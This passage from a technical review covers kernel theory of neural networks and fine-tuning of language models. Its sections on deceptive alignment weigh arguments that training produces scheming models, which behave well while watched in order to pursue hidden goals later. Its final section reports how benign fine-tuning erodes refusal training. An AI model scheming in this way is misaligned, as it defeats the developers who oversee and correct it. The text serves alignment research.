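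The author then retreated to the weaker claim that a fixed kernel does the minimum possible amount of transfer learning. To check this in kernel regression, suppose the old task taught the model a function $\phi$ perfectly. If the new target is also $\phi$, the model has nothing left to learn. But if the new target is $-\phi$, the model starts twice as far from it as a model that starts at zero. With noiseless labels, its expected squared error is then four times that of the model that started at zero, however many examples both train on. A network that had learned $\phi$ as a hidden feature would only have to flip the sign of one output weight.

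Wentworth had found a study in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to work, but the author noticed that the researchers had computed the kernel after training the network in the ordinary way. The author also cited a comparison in which finite networks' initial kernels were less accurate than the networks themselves, by 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Wentworth moved moderately towards the author's view. The objection is strong against using kernels computed at random weights to predict what pretraining produces, but much weaker against kernels computed after pretraining.

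In the discussion under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, one participant doubted that a theory of generalization needs to mention features at all. They argued that Bayesian learning only multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and that Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weights hypotheses by program length, learns no features. Someone replied that networks visibly work by learning features, so any prior that correctly predicted their behaviour would have to account for those features, at least implicitly.

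### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

Even a correct prior would predict the outcome of training only if training selected functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different random weights, each time recording its answers on the same 100 test images. Each pattern of answers counted as one function, so about $10^{30}$ functions were possible. They also drew a million functions from the Gaussian-process posterior.

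The two methods had 913 functions in common. These functions accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws, and their frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under either method.

The agreement weakened when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. This version used 50 test images.

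| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, posterior | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Test error, gradient descent | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Share of posterior draws on functions both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs on functions both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to how much prior probability varies between functions. With clean labels, some functions are so much more probable than others that the details of the optimizer hardly matter. With noisy labels, the posterior spreads over a huge number of functions, so those details matter more.

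They also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a smaller network on radar data, with several variants of gradient descent. But the posterior did not predict the effect of batch size. On the digits, with a different loss and the optimizer Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The NTK modeled training less accurately than the Gaussian process did. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the training runs, possibly because it assumes infinitely small steps.

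The near-perfect overlap on clean labels is less impressive than it seems for a space of $10^{30}$ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues noticed that errors on different images were nearly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. If so, two methods that agree on the error rates of 100 individual images will also agree on the probabilities of whole patterns of answers. All the tasks had two classes, the networks were wide enough for the Gaussian approximation to work, and no test set had more than 100 inputs. Two networks that gave the same answers on those inputs counted as the same function, even if they would behave very differently on a rare input outside the test set.

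### Counting arguments for deceptive alignment

**Deceptive alignment**, or scheming, is when a model has a goal its developers did not intend, recognizes that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue the goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming sets out, without endorsing, a strict version of a counting argument for expecting it. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs suitable goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to cooperate for now. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so training should usually produce a schemer.

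In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks always memorize their training data and fail on new data, since far more functions do that than generalize. They blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. The digit experiment shows that this assumption is badly wrong for functions. Of all the ways to label 100 images, only about one in $10^{25}$ makes three errors or fewer, but the trained networks averaged fewer than two errors.

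Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count weight settings or algorithms, not functions. Mingard and colleagues' result is relevant here because the posterior weighs functions by the volume of weights that produces them. The result supports inferring the likely outcome of training from that volume, but only for small tasks and wide networks. Nobody has measured the volume of weights that corresponds to scheming, and people on both sides admit they don't know enough about the space of weights to estimate it.

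To estimate how likely hidden misbehaviour is under a Gaussian-process prior, let an output of 1 be good behaviour and $-1$ bad. On an input similar to the training data, the posterior might have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Bad behaviour is then 20 standard deviations from the mean, and its density is lower than that of good behaviour by a factor of $e^{200}$. On an input unlike anything in the training data, the mean returns to 0, and good and bad behaviour are equally likely. A wide network of this kind could be dangerous on unfamiliar inputs because its behaviour there is arbitrary. Scheming would require coordinated bad behaviour across many unfamiliar inputs, and a kernel computed from random weights gives no reason to expect that.

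### Simplicity arguments

Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers the inductive biases of machine learning too poorly understood to support a single estimate, so he analyzes two scenarios separately. In one, the outcome depends strongly on the path of training, for example on whether a model acquires a goal before it understands what its developers want. In the other, training reaches much the same result by any path, and a general preference for simple and fast algorithms determines that result. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes the conclusion that gradient descent favours deceptive models because they are simpler than genuinely aligned ones. They are also slower, but penalizing slowness enough to exclude them would reduce performance too much.

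The simplicity claim is that an aligned model must contain a complicated goal, while a deceptive one can have a simple goal and infer how to behave from its understanding of training. Critics object that the deceptive model must still represent the developers' goal to imitate it, so its description may be only slightly shorter. If a prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit of description, a model that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. A small difference in length could therefore determine which kind of model training finds, if networks have a prior of this form.

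The best evidence that they do comes from work on random networks. Mingard and colleagues describe a bound on the probability $P(f)$ that random weights produce a function $f$,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network. The bound implies that complex functions are improbable. It doesn't imply that simple ones are probable, as the author of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* points out, and parity under a kernel prior is a simple function with very little probability.

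Some of the proven simplicity bias is quite crude. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, at infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens a preference for functions that give the same answer to most inputs. Even a single layer with no constant term has this kind of preference. With seven input bits, random weights make it give the same answer to all 128 inputs about once in 128 draws, although there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. This preference is very different from a preference for simple goals. $\tilde K$ also describes only the map from inputs to outputs, so it assigns the same value to two models with identical outputs, even if one is honest and the other is only pretending to be.

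| Argument | What decides the outcome | Where it leans on a kernel or infinite-width prior |
|---|---|---|
| There are more possible schemers | Equal weight for every goal | Nowhere |
| Equal weights would predict overfitting | The observed fact that networks generalize | Nowhere, though Gaussian processes offer an explanation of the fact |
| Count weight settings instead | Volume in the space of weights | In the step from volume to what training finds, which rests on tests against Gaussian processes |
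| Deceptive models are simpler | Length of the algorithm | Only if results on random networks serve as evidence that training prefers short algorithms |
| Deceptive models are slower | Amount of computation | Nowhere |
| The path of training decides | Order in which the model acquires goals and knowledge | Nowhere, and kernel regression excludes it, because its endpoint depends only on the data and the starting function |

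Most of these arguments would therefore be unaffected if kernel theory turned out to be a poor model of large networks. The main loss would be the best available evidence about how strongly training favors each alternative.

### Priors that allow features to change

Recent Bayesian theories keep the random-weights prior but drop the assumption of infinite width. Simon and colleagues describe them as starting from the Gaussian process, which is solvable, and adding the effects of finite width. The theories differ in how features adapt to the data. In some, the kernel changes while the neurons' activations stay Gaussian, while in others, such as the one in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, individual neurons specialize in one feature.

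Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose a way to estimate which of these will happen. They start with the probability that a random network resembles the target. Each training example can raise the odds of such a network by only a limited factor, so the number of examples needed is at least proportional to the negative logarithm of that initial probability. They then compare several ways a random network could resemble the target and choose the most probable.

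The estimates below are for a cubic single-index target with $d$ inputs and a network whose two hidden layers have $N_1$ and $N_2$ neurons. They omit constant factors.

| How the network represents the target | Examples needed | $d=100$, $N_1=N_2=1{,}000$ | The same with $N_1=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers stay as in the Gaussian process | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A few neurons in the second layer specialize | $\sqrt{N_2d}$ | 316 | 316 |
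| A few first-layer neurons specialize, and the whole second layer shifts slightly | $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$ | 464 | 215 |

With 1,000 neurons in each layer, the theory predicts that about $\sqrt{N_2/d}$, or three, of the second layer's neurons specialize. The Gaussian process describes typical random networks well, but it badly underestimates the chance of rare networks with these few specialized neurons, which are the kind that fitting the data selects.

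This changes which functions are most probable under the prior. A kernel that treats all directions alike gives the same eigenvalue to a cubic in one direction and a cubic that involves every input, whereas a finite network can be strongly biased towards the first. This also partly settles the forum dispute. A prior over functions can account for feature learning, as the sceptical participant thought, but a Gaussian prior with a fixed kernel cannot. For deceptive alignment, the implication is that a rule a few neurons can compute, whether honest or not, may be far more probable than it is under the infinite-width prior.

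Rubin and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling for small networks with two and three layers of weights and for a single attention layer. Their method is heuristic and does not yet cover full transformers or many interacting features. They also trained with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the posterior if it runs long enough, so their experiments test the description of the posterior but not whether ordinary training follows it. On that question they cite Mingard and colleagues, whose networks were close to the Gaussian-process limit. Where features do change, the choice of optimizer can also determine how a network generalizes, as the experiments with Muon showed.

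## Whether fine-tuning a language model is close to linear

Those theories start from random weights, but most alignment training starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining produces features such as those for grammar, facts and tone, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If that change is too small to alter the features, a kernel computed once at the pretrained weights should predict its effect. A developer could then forecast the effect of a set of safety examples before training on them.

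People who call fine-tuning "linear" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### Three meanings of "linear"

**Local linearity** means that a single training step changes the output by about as much as the first-order expansion at the current weights predicts. Any smooth network, even one trained from scratch, has this property if the steps are small enough, because the gradients are recomputed at each step.

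**Relative kernel stability** means that the empirical NTK may grow or shrink during training, but the ratios between its entries stay about the same:

$$K_t(x,x')\approx c(t)\,K_0(x,x').$$

If a step on one example initially affects a second input twice as much as a third, it still does so later.

**Whole-run linearity** means that the fine-tuned model's outputs are close to those of the model linearized around the pretrained weights and evaluated at the final weights.

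A network can have one of these properties without the others. In the earlier example, where training on a task raised a protected output from 1 to 1.6, training with small steps was locally linear throughout. But the kernel between the task input and the protected input rose from zero to 30% of the task input's kernel with itself, so the kernel was not relatively stable.

In the two-weight network started near zero, every kernel entry grew by the same factor of about a thousand, so relative stability was perfect. Whole-run linearity still failed badly, since the expansion around the starting point gives an output of 0.06 at the final weights, where the network actually outputs 1.

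Relative stability is still useful. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves that a model whose kernel changes only in this way follows the same path as one with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed. This is why the linearized two-weight network reached the correct output but took a different amount of time than the original network.

### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

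In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning stays close to linear over the whole training run. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with only 16 or 64 training examples per class. They then compared the results with kernel regression that used the NTK at the pretrained weights.

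One can turn such a model into a classifier by attaching a new output layer or by adding a prompt. For a film review, one can add "It was ___." and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it trailed by only 3 with one.

A theorem in the paper suggests why. It assumes that wider pretrained models fill in the blank better, until an infinitely wide one needs no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a very wide model then requires only a tiny change in its output, and the features stay fixed. Chizat and colleagues' $\kappa$ is likewise small when the output needs to change little. A randomly initialized output layer violates the assumption because its initial answers are wrong at any width. The assumption probably also fits less well when a pretrained model is taught to refuse requests it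 would otherwise fulfil than when it is taught to label reviews.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for five of the tasks, with prompts and ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
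| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| What kind of answer a question calls for (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, their threshold for doing about as well, on 12 of the 14 tasks. Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning followed the kernel, so they ran two more checks. They evaluated the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights to see whether it recovered at least half of the improvement, and they measured how much the kernel had changed. Eight tasks consistently met all three criteria.

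These thresholds were set by hand, and both are generous. A linearized model can pass with only half of the improvement that fine-tuning achieved. The kernel can change by an average relative distance of up to 2, so it can pass even if its entries typically triple. On SNLI and a similar task, MNLI, the kernel stayed within that limit in all five runs with 64 examples per class, but the linearized model failed in all five. A roughly stable kernel was therefore not enough to make fine-tuning close to linear over the whole run.

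Malladi and colleagues blame most of the failures on poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". However, this explanation doesn't fit all the results. The theorem would lead one to expect the kernel to do better on tasks where the pretrained model is already good, but the kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was much better than chance, and well on RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance.

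The amount of data may also matter. On five of the six tasks that compare two texts, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning when the number of examples quadrupled to 64 per class, though on most single-text tasks the gap shrank or stayed small. Göring and colleagues found that networks and kernels can look alike on small datasets and diverge on larger ones. Alignment training typically uses far more than 64 examples per class.

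The choice of optimizer also matters. On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam, the optimizer most often used for language models, did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task while keeping training linear, but that the larger rate they chose for its accuracy made training nonlinear. Developers usually choose learning rates for accuracy too.

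Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient, so the kernel becomes $\nabla f(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large, for instance late in training.

### Using a penalty to make fine-tuning linear

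Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, change the training so that it stays closer to the linear regime. They add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Despite the title, they state that their analysis applies only to fine-tuning with this penalty. They believe that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar built-in pull, but they leave that unproved.

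Their bounds are for squared loss and small steps. Let $E$ be the size of the initial error on the training set, $G$ a limit on the size of the output's gradient, and $H$ a limit on how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. After training for time $t$,

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le 2GE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, the right-hand side is $2GEt$, which grows without limit, but a penalty keeps it from exceeding $2GE/\lambda$. Doubling the penalty halves this limit on how far the weights can move.

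The gap between the outputs of the real and the linearized model satisfies

$$\lVert f_t-f_{\text{lin},t}\rVert\le 2G^2E\left(\frac{4HE}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

Over a long run, this bound grows in proportion to training time. It holds for the whole run only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the weights in the region where $G$ and $H$ are valid limits; otherwise, it holds only up to a certain time.

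A stronger penalty reduces the term with $H$, which comes from the changing gradients, but leaves the 1. The 1 remains because the proof trains the linearized model without the penalty, so that model keeps learning while the penalty holds the real network back. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the bound approaches $2G^2Et$, which is the furthest the linearized model's output could have moved. Increasing the penalty is therefore not enough to guarantee a close match between the two models.

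Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. They departed from the theory by using a variant of Adam, a different loss, and a rule that switches the penalty off whenever it would work against reducing the loss. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

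| Penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap to linearized model | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap to linearized model | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% |
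| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting values, but it did not always make fine-tuning closer to linear. On SST-2, fine-tuning with no penalty ended closer to its linearized model than fine-tuning with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 did. The strongest penalty gave the closest match to the linearized model on both tasks, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on SST-2 and 5.1 on CoLA compared with no penalty.

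Even the best match on SST-2 was not very close. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, was 0.32 with the strongest penalty and 0.54 with none. If these are averages per review, 0.54 is about the divergence between a model that is certain of an answer and one that gives it a probability of 58%. The same base model had passed Malladi and colleagues' test for kernel behaviour on SST-2, but that test used at most 128 training examples and a lenient threshold.

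Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose predicting how well fine-tuning will work from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Across datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when the condition number was lower. The number was much less informative within a single dataset, where a developer has to compare options to decide which layers to train. On a set of film reviews, it varied from about 10 to 5,900 depending on the choice of layers, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

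### Following training one step at a time

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, avoid the assumption of a fixed kernel by analysing each step separately. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities $\pi$ with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose one step trains the model to produce token $y'$ in context $x'$. In another context $x$, the log-probabilities change by

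$$\Delta\log\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)=-\eta\,A_t(x)\,K_t(x,x')\,G_t(x',y')+O(\eta^2).$$

$G_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For ordinary fine-tuning, it is the prediction error, which is the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the desired token and 0 elsewhere. $K_t$ is the empirical NTK of the logits, and it determines how a correction in one context changes the logits in the other. $A_t=I-\mathbf 1\pi_t^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. For longer answers, one sums the contributions of all the training tokens.

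The equation requires only local linearity, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $K_t$ has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of contexts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the equation to study why models refuse harmless requests, therefore tracks only the first token of each answer.

Ren and Sutherland use the equation to suggest a cause of some hallucinations. If the kernel between two questions is large, training on the answer to one also makes that answer's phrases more likely in response to the other, even where they are false.

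Ren and Sutherland also apply it to **direct preference optimization** (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In off-policy DPO, the answers come from a fixed dataset instead of the model being trained. Developers had noticed that long off-policy training can make even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland propose a mechanism for this, which they call the **squeezing effect**.

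Suppose a context has four possible one-token answers and $K$ is the identity matrix, so that each logit learns independently. A step against the rejected answer lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. The logit of the most likely remaining answer rises the most. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, answers whose logits rise less can become less likely than before. The table shows one such step with a learning rate of 1.

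| Answer | Before | After pushing down the rare answer | After pushing down the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.454 |
| The one raters prefer | 0.200 | 0.155 | 0.276 |
| Another answer | 0.190 | 0.146 | 0.259 |
| A rare answer | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When training pushed down an answer that was already rare, probability moved from the preferred answer to the model's most likely answer, which nobody had rated. Pushing down the most likely answer made the preferred answer more likely. This suggests one reason on-policy DPO, which uses answers sampled from the current model, often works better, since sampled answers are rarely improbable.

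DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. With one-token answers in the same context, the two pushes cancel for every other token, and the preferred answer gains. But longer answers diverge after a few words, and their tokens are then predicted in different contexts, so the pushes no longer cancel. The kernel carries the squeezing from the rejected answer's contexts to similar ones in the preferred answer. The upward push also weakens as the preferred answer becomes likely, while the prediction error for the rejected answer stays large however unlikely that answer gets. DPO scales down both pushes as the gap between the answers widens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this scaling is often too weak for rejected answers that are already improbable under the model. It attributes the problem to those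 easy examples rather than to preference optimization itself.

The squeezing comes from the softmax, so a linearized network would show it too. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace it to directions in logit space where the loss curves sharply. Their change to the output layer's training counteracts this curvature, and it consistently improved DPO on three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the theory carries over qualitatively, because a remedy derived from the mechanism worked in models of practical size, but the improvement does not show that the kernel was stable.

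### Building on a stable kernel

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the step equation from individual answers to a whole behaviour. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an answer from a set that counts as aligned, such as safe answers to harmful requests. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and an identity kernel, one step changes the score by

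$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(q_+-q_-)\cdot p\;-\;S\,\lVert q_+\rVert^2+(1-S)\,\lVert q_-\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data, and $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the model's distributions over aligned and unaligned answers. Huang and colleagues call the term with $p$ the driving force and the other two terms the rebound force. The two forces are two parts of the prediction error, and they cancel when the training answers follow the model's distribution.

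Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned and its unaligned answers are very diverse. If every aligned answer is the same sentence, $\lVert q_+\rVert^2=1$ and the rebound term is about $-0.9$. If the model spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten sentences, the term is only about $-0.09$. So a model that always refuses in the same words should lose its refusal behavior faster under later training than one that refuses in many ways.

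The proof holds the kernel fixed only within one step, so the formula needs only local linearity. But Huang and colleagues need relative kernel stability to draw conclusions about thousands of steps. They take this assumption from Ren and Sutherland and do not measure the kernel themselves.

The experiments testing these predictions used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though not every model in every experiment. As predicted, Gemma and Llama models that had learned safe answers from less diverse data lost safety faster than models that started equally safe but had learned from more diverse data. In another experiment, a model was trained towards a behaviour, then in reverse until its score returned to the starting value, and then towards the behaviour again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the model relearned.

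The reversed models kept a trace of that training. In one set of runs with Gemma, the base model gave the original safe answers an average log-probability per token of $-1.38$. In models that scored the same after reversal, the average was $-1.15$ if the original training lasted 128 steps and $-1.04$ if it lasted 1,024. A developer who tested only the behaviour would have missed this difference.

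Huang and colleagues describe these experiments as "consistency evidence" because they can't measure the forces directly in models of this size. Other theories could predict the same results. Huang and colleagues note that linear models can also keep hidden traces of earlier training that speed up relearning.

Support for the assumption itself comes from other studies. Huang and colleagues report that Ren and Sutherland tested it under similar conditions, with all weights trainable and limited amounts of training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* also found that language models' kernels changed during fine-tuning but kept much the same directional structure. Limited training favours this stability. Huang and colleagues used learning rates of one millionth or less and 8,192 examples per stage, and they say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial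 scale.

Stability on average can also hide a change in the few kernel entries that link a harmless task to a protected behaviour.

### Which results depend on which claim

| Result | What it needs | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression predicts the outcome of fine-tuning (Malladi and colleagues) | Whole-run linearity | Accuracy, the linearized model and the kernel's change, at 125 million parameters. Eight of 14 tasks consistently passed |
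| A penalty keeps fine-tuning near its linearized model (Rahimi Afzal and colleagues) | Smooth gradients near the pretrained weights, with the penalty meant to supply the linearity | The gap to the linearized model, at 125 million parameters |
| One step against an unlikely answer can lower the preferred one (Ren and Sutherland) | Local linearity | Follows from the mathematics. Luo and colleagues tested a related remedy at about 2 to 7 billion parameters |
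| Narrow safety training is easier to reverse, and reversed training leaves a trace (Huang and colleagues) | Local linearity for each step, relative kernel stability over the run | The predicted behaviour, but not the kernel, at about 2 to 8 billion parameters |

The strongest of the three claims, that fine-tuning is close to linear over the whole run, has therefore been tested directly only on the smallest model. We can't simply extrapolate from those tests to larger models. Malladi and colleagues' theorem suggests that larger models become more linear on tasks that pretraining has nearly solved, but it doesn't imply the same for behaviour that pretraining did not teach.

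A developer could test a larger model without computing its full kernel, because one directional derivative per input gives the linearized model's output. They could then check whether the linearized model refuses the same requests as the fine-tuned one, instead of inferring this from matching average accuracy.

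## Whether unrelated fine-tuning leaves safety training intact

A good deal of evidence shows that fine-tuning a chat model on data unrelated to safety, such as a company's support tickets or mathematics problems, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that does this expects the model to go on refusing them, and a geometric argument makes that expectation look reasonable.

### The orthogonality argument

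Suppose a model's refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space. To first order, a training step changes the refusals only through its component along those directions. If an unrelated task's gradient is orthogonal to all of them, training on that task should not weaken the refusals.

In high dimensions, a fine-tuning update seems likely to be nearly orthogonal to the weight directions that matter for safety. If an update points in a random direction among $n$ weights, on average a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length lies in any given $d$-dimensional subspace. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 safety directions, that is one part in 8 million. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proved that the fraction is rarely far from this average, so the harm from a random update should be tiny.

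Some evidence supports the premise that safety depends on few directions. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that different refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same direction, so one example can replace a whole batch.

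### What harmless data does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used as few as 100 Alpaca examples. Both teams then gave the models harmful requests and had another AI judge the answers.

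| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |

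Extra safety training beforehand didn't help much. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced its rate of harmful answers to zero, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

The larger numbers partly reflect aggressive training settings. Guo and colleagues went through the 100 examples five times at a fairly high learning rate, and Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had lost much more than its refusals. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2 and still found clear harm, which grew with higher learning rates and smaller batches. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that studies with cautious learning rates may have understated the problem. It also found that higher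 rates usually gave better accuracy on the new task, so developers have a reason to choose them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, point out that researchers usually run each experiment only once, that AI judges can disagree about the same answer, and that studies conflict on whether more passes through the data increase the harm. Even with this uncertainty, the random-update estimate is still too low, because it predicts practically no harm.

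### How a harmless first step can lead to harm

The simplest explanation is that real gradients aren't random and do overlap with the safety directions. Springer and colleagues ask what happens if they don't. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, $H$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and $P$ the projection onto the safety directions. With small steps, the weights follow the path

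$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg+O(t^3),$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. If $Pg=0$, the first term contributes nothing to the safety directions. The second term describes how the gradient turns as the weights move, and it produces a drift of $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$.

They measure harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's answers to safety prompts. This is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it has no linear term. Its leading term is $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how sensitive the answers' probabilities are to each direction in weight space. The safety directions are the leading eigenvectors of $F$. Putting the drift into this expression gives

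$$\text{harm}\approx\frac{t^4}{8}\,\big\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\big\rVert^2,$$

so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. A developer who checked the model early would find almost nothing wrong, and the later failure would look sudden.

The small network $f(x)=b\,(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ from earlier behaves this way because the task's first gradient is orthogonal to the gradient of the protected output, which should stay at 1. The table shows the network as training raises its task output from 0 to 2. Harm is half the squared error of the protected output.

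| Training time | Protected output | Harm | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.005 | 0.000011 | |
| 0.1 | 1.018 | 0.00016 | 14.5-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.066 | 0.0022 | 13-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.022 | 10-fold |
| End of training | 1.60 | 0.18 | |

The law describes only the beginning of training. By time 0.4 the growth has slowed noticeably because the task error driving it is shrinking.

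### What the law assumes

The theory assumes that the starting model is optimal for safety, so that harm has no first-order term, and that the fine-tuning gradient is nearly orthogonal to the safety directions. It also requires $PHg$, which Springer and colleagues call curvature coupling, to be nonzero. They describe the resulting harm as inevitable, but that holds only if the coupling exists, which the theory does not guarantee for a given task.

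If the gradient is only nearly orthogonal to the safety directions, with a small component $\varepsilon$ along one of them, that component causes a drift of $\varepsilon t$, which at first exceeds the quadratic drift. Harm therefore grows as $t^2$ at first, and the $t^4$ term dominates only later, if the expansion still holds by then.

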